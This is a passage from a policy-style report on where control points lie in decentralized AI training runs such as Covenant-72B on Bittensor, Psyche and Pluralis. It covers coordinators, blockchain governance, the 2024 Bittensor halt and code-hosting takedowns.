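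The system used at most 20 updates a round. On average, 24.4 peers submitted an update each round, and the validator selected 16.9 of those updates. Each peer had at least eight B200 chips, so a typical round used the work of at least about 135 chips. At least 70 blockchain identities contributed at some point.

The crypto news site Unchained reported more than 70 independent contributors on commodity hardware, but eight B200s are not commodity hardware, and the contributors may not all have been independent. Lidin and colleagues treat 70 as a minimum because a registered identity can change hands. But one party can also register several identities, so the true number of parties could be higher or lower than 70.

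Lidin and colleagues explain that they kept slightly more peers active than the run could use, so that a replacement was always ready. Judging by the averages, this reserve was probably thin. If seven or eight good peers had regularly been waiting behind a full group, the validator would have selected close to 20 updates a round. Many of the unused submissions probably failed its checks. If a state had removed three contributing peers and nobody had replaced them, the same amount of training would have taken about 22 percent longer.

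People at Covenant AI also watched the results and used their judgment to adjust the run while it was under way. When fewer peers took part than the schedule required, the team held the learning rate (which sets the size of each training step) constant for 13,500 steps, or about 450 rounds, before letting it fall again. Later, when progress stalled, the team reduced the weight of each round's combined update from 1 to 0.65.

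The peers were strangers who were free to change their own software, but the pay rules gave them a financial reason to use the same weight as the validator. A peer that kept the old weight would have ended each round with a different model from the validator's, which Gauntlet penalizes. In the 2025 version, each failed check multiplied part of a peer's score by 0.75, so five failures in a row cut that part to less than a quarter of its original value.

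Lidin and colleagues had tried letting peers and validators hold slightly different models, but they could not tell whether an update scored badly because it was poor or because the models had drifted apart. They concluded that everyone needed the same reference copy. An open, paid run therefore has a reason to centralize that a closed run lacks, because it has to compare the work of strangers. A closed run can rely on trust, but somebody has to decide whom to admit.

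### Where other projects put the same functions

The well-known projects each divide the work differently. The Hivemind column below describes how Prime Intellect used that volunteer-training software in 2024.

| Function | INTELLECT-1 | Psyche | Hivemind | Gensyn | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the model and methods | Prime Intellect | Nous Research | Prime Intellect | Gensyn, for the methods | Pluralis |
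| Admission and first contact | Prime Intellect's approval, then a private network from Tailscale | A contract on Solana, for approved contributors | Workers, through a shared lookup table | Identities on an Ethereum rollup | One Pluralis server |
| Tracking members and rounds | A master database | The same contract | The same lookup table | The rollup for members; no group-wide average to time | Every batch starts and ends on Pluralis machines |
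| Combining updates | Nodes, in a ring | Every client | Workers | Peers, by gossip | Machines that hold the same part of the model |
| Keeping copies of the model | Every node | Clients and Hugging Face | Every worker | Peers, without regular checkpoints | Pluralis in full, contributors in parts |

Hivemind comes closest to having no center. *OpenDiLoCo* (Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann, 2024) describes a setup with "no master node". The machines keep track of one another through a distributed hash table, a lookup table split among the members. A newcomer needs only the address of one current member. Prime Intellect tested this on a 1.1-billion-parameter model with four workers in Canada, Finland and two American states. The company rented all four, so the test showed that machines can coordinate without a central server but did not show that this works when strangers run them.

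Prime Intellect's next run, INTELLECT-1, was larger and more centralized. Thirty companies and individuals supplied its computers. Each node sent a signal to a master database every two seconds, and the system dropped any node that sent none for six seconds (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024, *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*). All the nodes communicated through a private network from the company Tailscale, because the communication software required one. If Tailscale had cut them off, the nodes would have continued training alone until the next exchange and then stalled.

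Copies of the model were much less of a weak point, because new nodes downloaded the model from existing ones. Each download took 30 to 60 minutes, while the other nodes waited. Prime Intellect began writing replacement communication software that would work over the ordinary internet, mainly because the private network slowed traffic between continents.

Later designs moved further from the Hivemind model. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a reinforcement-learning system in which only trusted central nodes update the model. According to the research firm Sacra, Prime Intellect now sells training as a cloud service that runs on chips it manages itself. This shift may have commercial as well as technical motives.

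Psyche instead put much of the coordinator on a blockchain. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* describes a smart contract on Solana that holds the list of participants and moves the run from one phase to the next.

1. The contract waits until a minimum number of clients (Psyche's word for peers) have connected.
2. The clients load the model, either from one another or from the hosting site Hugging Face.
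3. The contract issues a random number, which determines the data each client trains on and which clients act as witnesses.
4. The clients train, exchange results directly and update their copies of the model.
5. The witnesses confirm to the contract that results have arrived, and the next step begins.

In a Psyche run, about 90 percent of the clients' connections are direct, and relay servers carry the rest. If too few clients remain or too few witnesses report, the run saves the model and waits for new members, according to *Lambda's new strategic partnership with Nous Research* by LambdaClass, the software company that helped build the network. Driving away clients would therefore pause the run without destroying it.

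Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* describes the company's runs as coordinated by smart contracts "with no human intermediary". That description fits steps 1 to 5 but leaves out the choice of what to train. Nous Research planned to train Consilience on 20 trillion tokens, but after a first run of 1.2 trillion, it switched the network to parallel experiments and to further training of a 36-billion-parameter model from ByteDance.

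People controlled admission too. Nous Research's *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana* described a test network that would at first admit only approved computers. This may be because cheating is hard to detect. According to the company, two honest machines rarely produce exactly the same result because small rounding differences build up, so it is hard to set a tolerance that catches cheats without rejecting honest work. Nous Research called finding a practical verification method an open problem.

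*Gensyn RL Swarm* (2026), a post on the site of the blockchain company BlockEden.xyz, describes a gossip method that Gensyn uses instead of a group-wide average. Each peer exchanges updates with a few others, and changes spread through the group from there, so no machine has to collect everyone's work. Identity and payment, however, run through a single rollup, a secondary blockchain that records its transactions on Ethereum. A peer cut off from the rollup could still compute but could not get paid.

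Pluralis kept the most control for itself. It had its own machines in every stage, so it held the complete model, while each contributor held a fragment. *Decentralized Training Looms* (Long, 2024), an essay by the company's founder, had argued that several nodes must hold each fragment, or departing members would take parts of the model with them. In the 2026 run, the company's own machines guaranteed that this would not happen.

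This makes Pluralis harder to replace than Covenant AI. If Covenant AI's staff had vanished, every peer would still have had a full, recent copy of the model, whereas contributors to the Pluralis run would have had only the middle sections of theirs if Pluralis had vanished. Splitting the model this way protects its value, but it also means that a state could end the run by shutting down one company.

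### What a lost day costs

The published settings of Covenant-72B make it possible to estimate the damage from a short outage. Each peer processed 192 passages of 2,048 tokens at every step and took 30 steps a round. With 16.9 contributing peers, one round therefore handled

$$192 \times 2{,}048 \times 30 \times 16.9 \approx 199 \text{ million tokens}$$

At that rate, 1.1 trillion tokens take about 5,500 rounds. Each round lasted 20 minutes plus 70 seconds, so the whole run would take about 81 days of continuous training. This is approximate because some peers had more than eight chips and may have processed more than the standard amount.

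If police seized a server or Cloudflare closed the buckets, and the run resumed 24 hours later, the collective would lose 68 rounds, or about 1.2 percent of the run. If all the peers also had to restart from a checkpoint six hours old, they would repeat 17 rounds, and the total loss would reach 1.5 percent. Usually the loss would be smaller, because the peers hold the current model themselves and would have to repeat only the unfinished round.

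The 24.4 active peers had at least 195 chips between them, or about 4,700 chip-hours a day. At an assumed rental price of \$4 per chip-hour, a one-day stoppage would also waste about \$19,000 of chip time, less whatever the owners earned by renting the chips to someone else in the meantime.

None of this would give organizers much reason to abandon a run or avoid starting another. Losing a day disrupts the run, but it raises the cost by only about 1 percent and barely changes the chance of success. A state would have to keep the run offline half the time to double the time it takes.

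An operator can also leave a network permanently without any pressure from a state. Covenant AI left Bittensor on 9 April 2026, a month after it published the model, in a dispute over who controlled the network, as The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reported. Training had already finished, so the departure did not interrupt it.

If the company had left halfway through instead, after about 40 days, the peers would still have had the current model and could have kept averaging updates as long as some validator published a list. But someone would have had to supply the remaining data, decide when to change the learning rate and notice when progress stalled. If a successor had needed 60 days to take over, the run would have lasted 141 days instead of 81. If nobody had taken over, training would have ended there, leaving the contributors with a usable but weaker model and giving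 anyone planning a similar run reason to doubt that it would finish.

A team taking over from Covenant AI could have used the public methods and the intermediate checkpoints the company had released under an open license. Yet the four best-known large runs came from four companies, each with its own software, and few people outside Covenant AI had shown that they could keep a 72-billion-parameter run going with unvetted peers. The operator's experience was probably the slowest part of the system to replace, so a denial strategy would have to target it. Whether a state could lawfully act against such an operator is a separate question.

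### Tolerating lost workers and losing the coordinator

Developers often cite fault tolerance as evidence that their runs cannot be shut down. The most thorough test of it comes from Google. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush et al., 2026) redesigns DiLoCo so that groups of chips no longer wait for one another. Each group, called a learner, trains its own copy of the model at its own pace. A central program, the syncer, collects pieces of the learners' models, merges them and sends the result back. It can proceed after receiving pieces from only one learner, though it normally waits briefly for others.

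The team simulated a system of 1.2 million chips, each failing once a year on average, so that one failed about every 26 seconds. With conventional training that shrinks when chips fail and grows back when they recover, the system spent 58 percent of its time on useful work. With eight independent learners it spent 88 percent, and at least one learner was always running. A 5-billion-parameter model trained under simulated failures did about as well on text and image tests as one trained without them. The team's real hardware was on the order of a thousand chips.

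The simulated breakdowns affected the learners' chips but not the syncer, which holds the shared model, the count of completed steps and the running record of past changes that it uses to smooth each update. Douillard and colleagues ran the syncer on ordinary processors, which they describe as highly stable. Focusing on learner failures makes sense for accidents, because a random failure among many thousands of parts will almost always hit a learner, and protecting against that gives engineers most of the benefit. But a court order or a cyberattack isn't random and would target the syncer directly.

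If the syncer disappeared, the learners would keep training because they never wait for it, but they would train separately and their eight models would drift apart. Their count of completed steps would freeze, so they could not detect the end of the run. A learner that crashed could not rejoin, since recovery begins with a message from the syncer. The operators could rebuild from a checkpoint, which the team keeps for extreme failures. They could also start a new syncer from one learner's copy, but this would lose the record of past changes.

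Google can do this easily because it owns every machine and can order them all to connect to the new syncer. In a collective, the members would first have to agree on who runs the new syncer and which copy to use. Decoupled DiLoCo therefore makes a run much more tolerant of lost workers but still needs a coordinator, and the paper doesn't claim otherwise.

In practice, a decentralized run can tolerate only limited losses of workers. INTELLECT-1 coped well when nodes joined or left one at a time. When four of its 12 nodes disappeared at once, Jaghouar and colleagues judged that the loss could destabilize training and went back to a checkpoint. Ordinary departures are spread out over time, but a state that acted against several hosts on the same day would cause the simultaneous loss that a run handles worst, although a checkpoint would still limit the damage.

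Gossip methods let every peer combine updates, so that function no longer has to be central. But they make scoring harder because the peers' models are never quite identical, as Covenant AI's staff found with their early version. This might not matter in a network of friends, but a network that pays strangers would still need a trusted way to measure what each participant had earned.

A run needs two things to survive the loss of its coordinator: several independently operated copies of the coordinator's records, and a rule set in advance for what happens when a copy fails. Blockchains provide both. Psyche's contract runs on all the computers that process Solana's transactions, so police could not remove it by seizing one of them. This protects the list of members, the clock and the assignment of data, but Nous Research still chooses the model and approves contributors. Using Solana also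 makes every run on the network depend on the people who operate and upgrade the blockchain.

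## Who can halt or redirect the blockchain underneath

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep so that none of them can change it alone. Some chains have hundreds of independent operators, while others depend on one foundation and a few keys. Bittensor, which Covenant AI used to train its 72-billion-parameter model, still depends on a foundation, which halted the whole chain in July 2024. Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026 after a dispute over who really controlled the chain.

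### What the chain does for a training run

Bittensor consists of many subnets, each a separate market for one kind of AI work. Covenant AI trained its model on Subnet 3, which it called Templar. For each subnet, the chain keeps a register of participants, records the scores for their work and pays them in newly issued tokens, known as emissions. The main token is TAO, and each subnet also has its own token, called alpha. Bittensor calls the peers who do the work miners.

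Training takes place on the peers' own machines. Covenant AI's Gauntlet software, which coordinated the peers, ran on top of the blockchain (Clark, 2026, *ImportAI 449*).

Bittensor has two kinds of validators. Scoring validators judge the miners' work, and block validators, also called authorities, write transactions into the ledger. The table shows who held each kind of power over the chain in 2026.

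| Power | Who holds it in Bittensor | What they could do to a training run |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and finalizing blocks | A list of approved authorities | Stop registration, scoring and pay for everyone |
| Upgrading the code | Three key-holders, two of whom must sign | Change any rule, including who gets paid |
| Scoring the work | Scoring validators, in proportion to their stake | Cut one miner's pay to nothing |
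| Steering emissions between subnets | Anyone who trades subnet tokens, large holders above all | Shrink the budget of the whole run |
| Owning the subnet | Whoever has the owner key | Change how the pay is split |

Pausing transactions needs no key of its own. The authorities can stop writing blocks, or an upgrade can make the chain refuse transactions.

### How many operators can stall a chain

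Many newer chains confirm blocks by a vote. They use Byzantine fault tolerance, a family of methods that keep honest computers in agreement even when others crash or lie. These methods work only while less than a third of the voting weight is faulty. Call the total weight $n$, the faulty weight $f$ and the weight that must approve a block $q$. The honest computers must be able to reach $q$ without the faulty ones, so $q \le n - f$. Any two approvals must also have an honest voter in common, because otherwise the chain could approve two contradictory blocks. This requires $2q - n > f$. Together, the two conditions give

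$$n > 3f$$

Such chains usually require approval from more than two-thirds of the weight, so anyone with a third can stall them by staying silent.

The Nakamoto coefficient is the smallest number of operators who together have enough weight to disrupt a chain. Suppose a chain needs more than two-thirds of the weight to approve a block, and its seven operators hold 22, 17, 15, 14, 12, 11 and 9 percent. If the largest goes offline, the other 78 percent can still approve blocks. If the two largest go offline, only 61 percent remains and the chain stalls, so the coefficient for stalling is two. Approving blocks over the other operators' objections would take the four largest, who hold 68 percent. A government could therefore stop this chain with court orders against the two largest operators, or control it with orders against the four largest.

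Motepalli and Jacobsen (2023), in *How Does Stake Distribution Influence Consensus?*, measured ten chains on which voting weight depends on stake, and found stake heavily concentrated among a few validators. They propose counting only the square root of each stake, which would roughly double the stalling coefficient on average. But a rich validator can gain weight by posing as several poorer ones. For example, one account with a stake of 100 has a weight of 10, while four accounts with 25 each have a combined weight of 20.

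The coefficient is also too high if it counts validators run by one organization as independent. This matters for Bittensor, which still uses "proof of authority", according to its *Chain consensus*. Under this system, only approved servers, called authorities, may write blocks or vote to make them final. Other people can run nodes that check the ledger, but neither running a node nor owning TAO makes them an authority. If there were 20 authorities with equal votes, the coefficient would be seven, because seven could prevent any block from becoming final. But the true coefficient would be one if a single foundation ran all 20.

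### The halt of July 2, 2024

The halt followed a theft carried out through a fake software package rather than the blockchain's own code. On May 22, 2024, someone with leaked credentials for PyPI, the public registry from which Python programmers download software, uploaded a fake version of the Bittensor package. The Opentensor Foundation, which developed and ran the network, did not release the real version until that evening.

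Manifold's *Bittensor PyPi Hack* (2024), a post-mortem by a company that builds on Bittensor, traces the theft to changes in a single file. Whenever a user unlocked a wallet, the fake package sent the keys to a web address that looked like the foundation's. The thief then waited almost six weeks. The Block's *Bittensor identifies vulnerability behind \$8 million exploit in post-mortem* (2024) and Manifold's account together give this sequence for the evening of July 2, in UTC:

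- At 7:06 p.m., the thief began to empty wallets.
- At 7:20, the thief started moving TAO to Ethereum over a bridge, a service that exchanges tokens between chains. The first two transfers, 3,000 TAO in all, went through.
- At 7:26, the foundation noticed an abnormal volume of transfers.
- At 7:31, Manifold and the bridge's operators shut the bridge. The thief didn't notice and sent another 10,000 TAO into it.
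- At 7:41, the foundation put the network's validators behind a firewall and the chain into safe mode, which stopped all transactions.

The thief took about 32,000 TAO, then worth \$8 million. On the morning of July 4, the chain was still closed, and a public record showed no transactions on it for about 35 hours. The foundation was checking its code and planned to reopen the chain gradually.

The halt shows that in July 2024 one organization, the foundation, could prevent every Bittensor user from making a transaction. The foundation described the protocol as uncompromised, so it had chosen to stop a working chain. It did so within 15 minutes of noticing the theft, which left no time for token holders to vote. The episode does not show that the foundation could also have reversed the theft without a lasting split among users. It asked exchanges to help trace the money instead.

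A 35-hour halt would be a minor setback for a training run. If every peer in the Covenant-72B run had stopped for that long, the run would have lost about 99 of its roughly 5,500 rounds, or 1.8 percent.

### Three keys and the quarrel with Covenant AI

Being able to upgrade a blockchain's code gives more control than being able to stop it. On Bittensor, privileged changes go through an account called sudo, named after the Unix command that gives an administrator full control of a computer. According to Bittensor's *Governance*, a guide from mid-2026, three Opentensor Foundation keys control this account. The key holders are known as the triumvirate, and Bittensor's roadmap describes them as trusted developers appointed by the foundation. Two of the three must sign each privileged change.

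Rao Foundation's *RaoFoundation/subtensor v431*, the release notes for a July 2026 upgrade, describes two approvals. An automated build system gives one, and the upgrade runs as soon as the triumvirate gives the other. Outsiders can rebuild the program from its public code to check that it matches the proposed upgrade, but they can't vote on it.

Sam Dare, the founder of Covenant AI, centered his complaint on this arrangement when he announced the company's departure on April 9, 2026. He claimed that Jacob Steeves, a co-founder of Bittensor, controlled the triumvirate in practice and changed the network whenever he liked, "without process and without consensus", as The Block reported. Dare also alleged that Steeves had suspended emissions to Covenant AI's three subnets, stopped the team from moderating its own chat channels, declared its infrastructure obsolete, and timed token sales to hurt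 the company.

Steeves replied the next day that he could not suspend emissions, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). He said he had sold some of his tokens in the three subnets because the subnets were not running and were destroying nearly all of their miners' rewards. He put the sales at less than 1 percent of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He admitted temporarily stopping Dare from deleting other people's posts, which he called honest criticism, and said he did not understand what the charge about infrastructure meant. He did not respond to the claim that he controlled the upgrade keys.

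The two accounts of the emissions can be reconciled. Since December 2025, a subnet's share of new TAO had depended on how much TAO investors moved into or out of it. A large investor could therefore cut a subnet's income by selling, without any special key, and to the subnet's owner this might feel much like a suspension. An actual suspension would have required a privileged transaction, which would have been recorded on the chain, and the press reports on the dispute cite no such record. They do confirm that the co-founder's trades could affect a critic's budget.

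The official documents partly support Dare's wider charge. A small group appointed by the foundation controlled upgrades, but no document shows that Steeves controlled its other members.

Dare's conduct also drew criticism. *The Bittensor Schism* (2026), from TAO Daily, a news site for the Bittensor community, reports that he sold subnet tokens worth about 37,000 TAO, or \$10 million, within hours of the announcement. Many investors concluded that the statement about principle was a pretext for selling. The owner of another subnet claimed that Steeves had built the first versions of Templar and Grail, another Covenant AI subnet, and given them to Dare for free.

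TAO fell from \$338 to \$285 within two hours. The Defiant's *TAO Tanks 20% as Major Subnet Developer Accuses Bittensor Founder* puts the low at about \$253, a 25 percent drop that erased close to \$900 million of market value. Templar's token lost 63 percent in a day, after rising about 400 percent in the month before. The accusation and the sale came so close together that nobody can separate their effects, but the \$10 million sale was small compared with the \$900 million loss, so most of the damage came from other people losing confidence.

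### What became of the subnet

BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reports that community miners then restarted all three subnets from public code with no central operator. TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live. Const Is Cooking* (2026) gives a different account of Subnet 3, reporting that Steeves, who goes by Const online, rebuilt it himself within four days under the name Teutonic. He also dropped Covenant AI's method of pooled training.

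Teutonic is a contest in which each miner takes the current best model, tries to improve it alone with any hardware and data, and submits the result. If the new model predicts a test text clearly better than the old one, it becomes "king", and under the April rules its owner received all of the miners' pay until somebody else won. Because miners don't have to average their updates in rounds, an outsider has fewer points at which to interrupt the contest, but someone still has to run the comparisons.

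Steeves had promised a trillion-parameter model, but the contest produced one with 8.6 billion parameters. According to Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, the competition ran from June 2 to August 10, 2026, with 2,163 duels and 203 changes of king. The winner averaged 62 percent on 11 standard tests, against 58 percent for the much larger Covenant-72B. The subnet survived the loss of its operator and produced a better model, but it survived because a co-founder of the chain, with money and a following, took over at once. State action against both Covenant AI and Steeves would have been a much harder test of the network.

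The rescue left Dare with the owner key for Subnet 3, because nobody could change a subnet's owner key. TAO Daily's *Bittensor Community Presses Const on the Conviction Upgrade* reports that he could keep collecting the owner's 18 percent of emissions after leaving. Steeves asked people not to buy the subnet's token until this was settled.

Bittensor responded with a rule called conviction, which its *Releases* page lists among the changes of July 2026. Investors lock up a subnet's tokens in support of a key, and the longer they lock them up, the more conviction the key has. A challenger with enough conviction can take over the subnet. Under Bittensor's *Conviction Normalization* (2026), one key must reach an 18 percent threshold on its own.

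A government could also use this to gain influence over a subnet without going to court. If a subnet's eligible tokens were worth \$50 million, an 18 percent position would cost \$9 million, plus any price increase caused by the buying. As owner, the government could publish new rules for scoring the work, but the scoring validators would have to adopt them. It could not stop the miners' pay by changing the split of emissions, because an upgrade in October 2026 guaranteed miners at least 33 percent of a subnet's emissions.

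### How far the handover has gone

Bittensor's leaders do not deny that control is concentrated. When Steeves stepped down as chief executive of the Opentensor Foundation in early 2026, he acknowledged that the foundation still ran key nodes, according to TAO Daily's *Recap of Bittensor's Novelty Search*. The network's own documentation shows that BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's Two-Front Governance Crisis* (2026) is wrong to describe governance after that change as a matter for the chain's participants, with no central body able to overrule them.

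Under the roadmap, the foundation has to hand over block validation, the sudo account and the process for deciding on changes. Progress on all three has been slow.

In May 2026, Steeves promised on-chain governance "this summer" and said the foundation would then dissolve itself, according to TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor's Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet*. A June draft of the Bittensor documentation wrongly gave June 24 as the date the new system had gone live. Bittensor's *Governance Plan*, updated on August 3, warns that the system is still in development and that the chain uses sudo for privileged operations. The network's release list, which runs through October and describes the next upgrade, mentions neither the new governance system nor a change in who validates blocks.

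The developers plan to let token holders elect the authorities that validate blocks by putting stake behind them. In August 2026, the documentation gave an estimated target of roughly a year for this, with no fixed date. One obstacle is a feature that hides pending transactions so that nobody can profit by trading ahead of them. The feature relies on an encryption key that the current block validator holds, so it works only if everyone trusts the validators. The developers also have to work out how to pay elected validators.

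The planned governance system would have two stages. A member of a selected group of up to 20 people proposes a change, and two of the three triumvirate members must approve it within seven days. The proposal then waits between one and two days while up to 32 large stakeholders and subnet owners vote. It fails if at least 51 percent object and takes effect at once if at least 75 percent agree. Otherwise, it takes effect when the wait ends.

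This would make secret or sudden changes much harder, but the second stage has no effect until the 32 seats are filled. Seventeen people could then block an upgrade that a government had forced on the triumvirate if they noticed it within a day or two, since silence counts as consent. No change can begin without the triumvirate, so two key-holders could still prevent any reform or repair.

### Who decides what the miners earn

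A scoring validator's influence depends on its stake. Bittensor's rule for combining scores, Yuma Consensus, limits how much praise a miner can receive. Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, give the limit for miner $j$ as the highest score that validators with at least half of the stake support:

$$\overline{W}_j = \max\Big\{ w : \sum_{i:\, W_{ij} \ge w} S_i \ge 0.5 \Big\}$$

Here $W_{ij}$ is the score that validator $i$ gives to miner $j$, and $S_i$ is that validator's share of the stake. The chain lowers any score above the limit to the limit.

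Suppose three validators with 40, 35 and 25 percent of the stake give a miner scores of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. Validators with 75 percent of the stake gave at least 0.5, so the limit is 0.5, and the chain counts the 0.8 as 0.5. This rule protects the network from a minority that inflates the scores of miners it favors. But if the two larger validators both gave zero, the limit would be zero, and the miner would earn nothing whatever score the smallest validator gave. Whoever controls more than half the stake in a subnet can therefore prevent anyone from being paid.

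Lui and Sun collected 6.7 million daily records of stake and rewards, covering 121,567 wallets in all 64 subnets between March 2023 and February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1 percent of wallets held 90 percent of the stake and received 24 percent of the rewards. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1 percent of the wallets together held a majority of the stake.

They also compared pay with performance. The correlation between stake and reward was between 0.80 and 0.95 among scoring validators and between 0.50 and 0.80 among miners. Miners' rewards correlated with validators' trust in their work at only 0.10 to 0.30.

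Some of these figures overstate how concentrated stake is. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1, averaged 0.98 for stake. Most wallets belong to miners, many of whom have little stake, and this raises the coefficient. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which antitrust authorities use, adds up the squares of all the shares, so tiny holders affect it less. It averaged 0.14, which counts as unconcentrated by the American cut-off that Lui and Sun list. The median was 0.089, the same as for a subnet in which about 11 wallets had equal shares.

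For someone who wants to control a subnet's pay, 11 is the more useful number, since six of those 11 would form a majority. But a wallet doesn't always represent one person. One investor may have several wallets, which would make the true number smaller, while a validator may hold stake for thousands of small investors who could move it elsewhere.

Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, another decentralized AI company, so they have a commercial interest in the comparison. Their data are public but end just before a major change to Bittensor's token system and more than a year before the Covenant-72B release. The data cover only the stake behind scores, which gives nobody a vote on blocks or upgrades. Lui and Sun propose capping each wallet's influence at the 88th percentile, which would raise the share of wallets needed for a majority to about 20 percent. As with square-root voting, a large holder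 could get around the cap by splitting its stake among several wallets.

### Freezing one account, or losing the whole chain

The Bittensor halt stopped everyone in order to stop one thief, but validators can sometimes block only the thief's accounts. Validators on Sui, another blockchain, did this in May 2025 after a thief took about \$220 million from Cetus, an exchange on that chain. A transaction on Sui needs approval from validators with more than two-thirds of the stake, so validators with a third of the stake can block it. Within hours, enough validators refused all transactions from the thief's accounts to freeze about \$160 million, while other users could still make transactions. A week later, validators with about 90 percent of the stake voted for an upgrade that moved the frozen money without the thief's signature, so that Cetus could repay its customers.

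Sui's many separate validators acted together quickly even without a single firewall, and they did so willingly because the target was a thief and the victims were their own users. A government that wanted validators to freeze the accounts of people training a language model would have to convince or compel operators in many countries. If it succeeded, a selective freeze would be a more credible threat than halting the whole chain, because it would hardly affect other users.

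Psyche, the Nous Research network, keeps its member list and timetable in a contract on Solana, so an accidental outage of the chain could disable its coordinator. In February 2024, a software bug stopped Solana for about five hours, until operators installed a corrected version and restarted the chain together. If that happened during a Psyche run, clients could finish their current step, but the contract could not record the witnesses' reports or begin the next step. Training would pause, and every client would still have a recent copy of the model. Five hours is about a quarter of one percent of the length of Covenant-72B's training run.

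A state would have little reason to attack Solana to stop Psyche. It would have to reach enough of the chain's hundreds of validators to control a third of the stake, and it would interrupt payments and trading for many people who have no connection to Psyche. Psyche's contract is an easier target. By default, the developer of a Solana program has a key that can change it, and a court could order whoever has that key to use it. Nous Research could then run the same timetable on an ordinary server.

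### Orders, forks and training without the chain

If someone has the power to halt a blockchain, a government can direct an order to them. On Bittensor in 2026, an order to two of the three key-holders could stop payments to a subnet, and they could comply in minutes. The foundation that appointed them can identify them, they have something to lose, and the government can lift its threat once they obey. They therefore meet most of the conditions for coercion that a volunteer on an unknown home computer fails to meet. The prospect of such an order might also discourage a company from building a business on the chain. Dare claimed, similarly, that he could no longer raise money on a network that one man could undermine.

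A court order to halt the whole chain would need a legal basis, and the damage to bystanders would weigh against it. It would freeze the property of everyone who owned TAO, including miners on subnets that have nothing to do with training, because of a training run that is probably lawful. BlockEden.xyz put the market value of TAO at about \$2.3 billion in April 2026. Cutting off one subnet would be more proportionate, but its members could register another unless the government kept watching for new registrations.

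Users can also abandon a chain whose operators give in to pressure. Because the code and the ledger are public, anyone can start a copy, called a fork, with different people in charge. This happened to the Steem blockchain in 2020, after Justin Sun bought the company behind it and exchanges used their customers' tokens to vote in block producers who supported him. Within three weeks, opponents launched a copy named Hive, which preserved other users' balances but left out the tokens Sun had bought.

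A Bittensor fork would need new authorities, exchanges willing to trade its token, and agreement on which copy to join. The new token might have no value at first. People who earn their living from TAO would have more reason than people who care mainly about the model to stay with the original chain and obey its new rules.

Halting or redirecting the blockchain would not necessarily stop training, because peers in a run like Covenant-72B could keep exchanging updates without it. They would lose their pay, and how long they kept working would depend on why they joined. Covenant AI announced that it would continue its training work away from Bittensor.

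Government pressure could also lead the people who control the chain to give up that control sooner. When Steeves gave up his position, he argued that Bittensor could not call itself unstoppable while a small group controlled the chain. A foundation ordered by a court to halt a subnet would have a strong reason to finish handing over control before another order arrived.

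## Code repositories, package registries and weight distribution

Upgrading a blockchain or a training program requires getting new software onto other people's machines. Most collectives use GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary that hosts code, and the Python registry PyPI, and they usually publish finished models on Hugging Face. American courts have jurisdiction over all three, but some of what they distribute is easier to replace than the rest. Anyone can copy source code, since it is text. Peers get new versions through an update channel, which works only while they trust what comes through it. Trained weights take months of computing to produce, but they can be copied in less than an hour.

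### Removing source code

Most programmers keep their code in Git, where a copy of a project normally includes its whole history. When GitHub removes a repository, it takes down the best-known copy, but other people still have theirs.

In October 2020, the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) demanded that GitHub remove youtube-dl, a free program for downloading videos. GitHub removed it, along with several forks (copies kept by other GitHub users) that the demand also named, according to TorrentFreak's *RIAA Takes Down Popular Open Source YouTube-DL Software*. Slashdot's *RIAA's YouTube-DL Takedown Ticks Off Developers and GitHub's CEO* reports that hundreds of new copies appeared within days, many of them on GitHub. One user added the code to the repository where GitHub publishes takedown notices, according to *GitHub blocks public access to youtube-dl after RIAA issues DMCA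 notice*. The finished program was still available on the project's own website. GitHub reinstated youtube-dl in November, about three and a half weeks after removing it. The digital rights group EFF called the RIAA's demand an abuse of the takedown procedure.

The Tornado Cash case involved a more serious threat, because breaking sanctions can be a crime. Tornado Cash is a program that hides where cryptocurrency payments come from. In August 2022, after the US Treasury sanctioned it, GitHub removed its repositories and suspended its developers' accounts. About two weeks later Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, put copies back on GitHub under his own name. The risk of prosecution may be why this copy, the best known, took two weeks to appear instead of a few days. GitHub restored the originals in September, once the Treasury had explained that people could lawfully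 publish the code.

A training collective would lose even less. Every machine in a run already has the software, so the run would continue. Copies would also be easy to find. GitHub's page for RaoFoundation, which holds Bittensor's chain code, shows 319 forks. For a while, though, newcomers would have trouble telling a genuine copy from a doctored one, and they could lose money to a doctored one, as users of a fake Bittensor package did in 2024.

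### The right to ship updates

Anyone with a copy of Bittensor's code can start a new network, but only a few people can change the existing one. Bittensor lists 11 upgrades for July and August 2026, about one every six days.

Bittensor's *Release process* describes how an upgrade reaches the network. When developers merge a change into the main repository, an automated system on GitHub builds the new version once and tries it on a development network, then on a test network. After a reviewer approves it, the system submits the same version to the three key-holders to sign. The chain stores its own program, so an upgrade takes effect on every node at once, and node operators don't have to install anything to keep following the chain.

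Miners and validators use the Python package to communicate with the chain. A new stable version appears on PyPI only after the matching upgrade is live, and each user decides when to install it.

An order to GitHub could stop the repository, the automated builds and the ready-made server images together, because all three are on GitHub. It would not stop the chain, and nobody could use a GitHub account alone to rewrite the chain's rules. An order to PyPI would affect the package's name, "bittensor", and the usual installation command fetches whatever PyPI offers under that name. Developers could publish the same software elsewhere within hours, but users would have to learn the new address from someone they trusted.

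BlockEden.xyz reported that on April 2, 2026, the Opentensor Foundation transferred nine core repositories, including those for Bittensor's Python tools and command-line program, to a new organization called Latent 11. The article cites two of the repositories at their new address but no announcement from either organization, so the date and the number of repositories are uncertain. BlockEden.xyz warned that Latent 11 had become the only maintainer of software that everyone used, whereas Ethereum has at least five independent teams whose programs are interchangeable.

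Latent 11 held that position only briefly. In July, *The V431 Upgrade* (Arbos, 2026) announced that the chain, the Python tools, the command-line program and the documentation now came from a single repository under RaoFoundation. The announcement does not mention Latent 11. Users had to uninstall two older packages before installing the new one. If BlockEden.xyz is right about April, control of the main route for updates changed twice in about three months.

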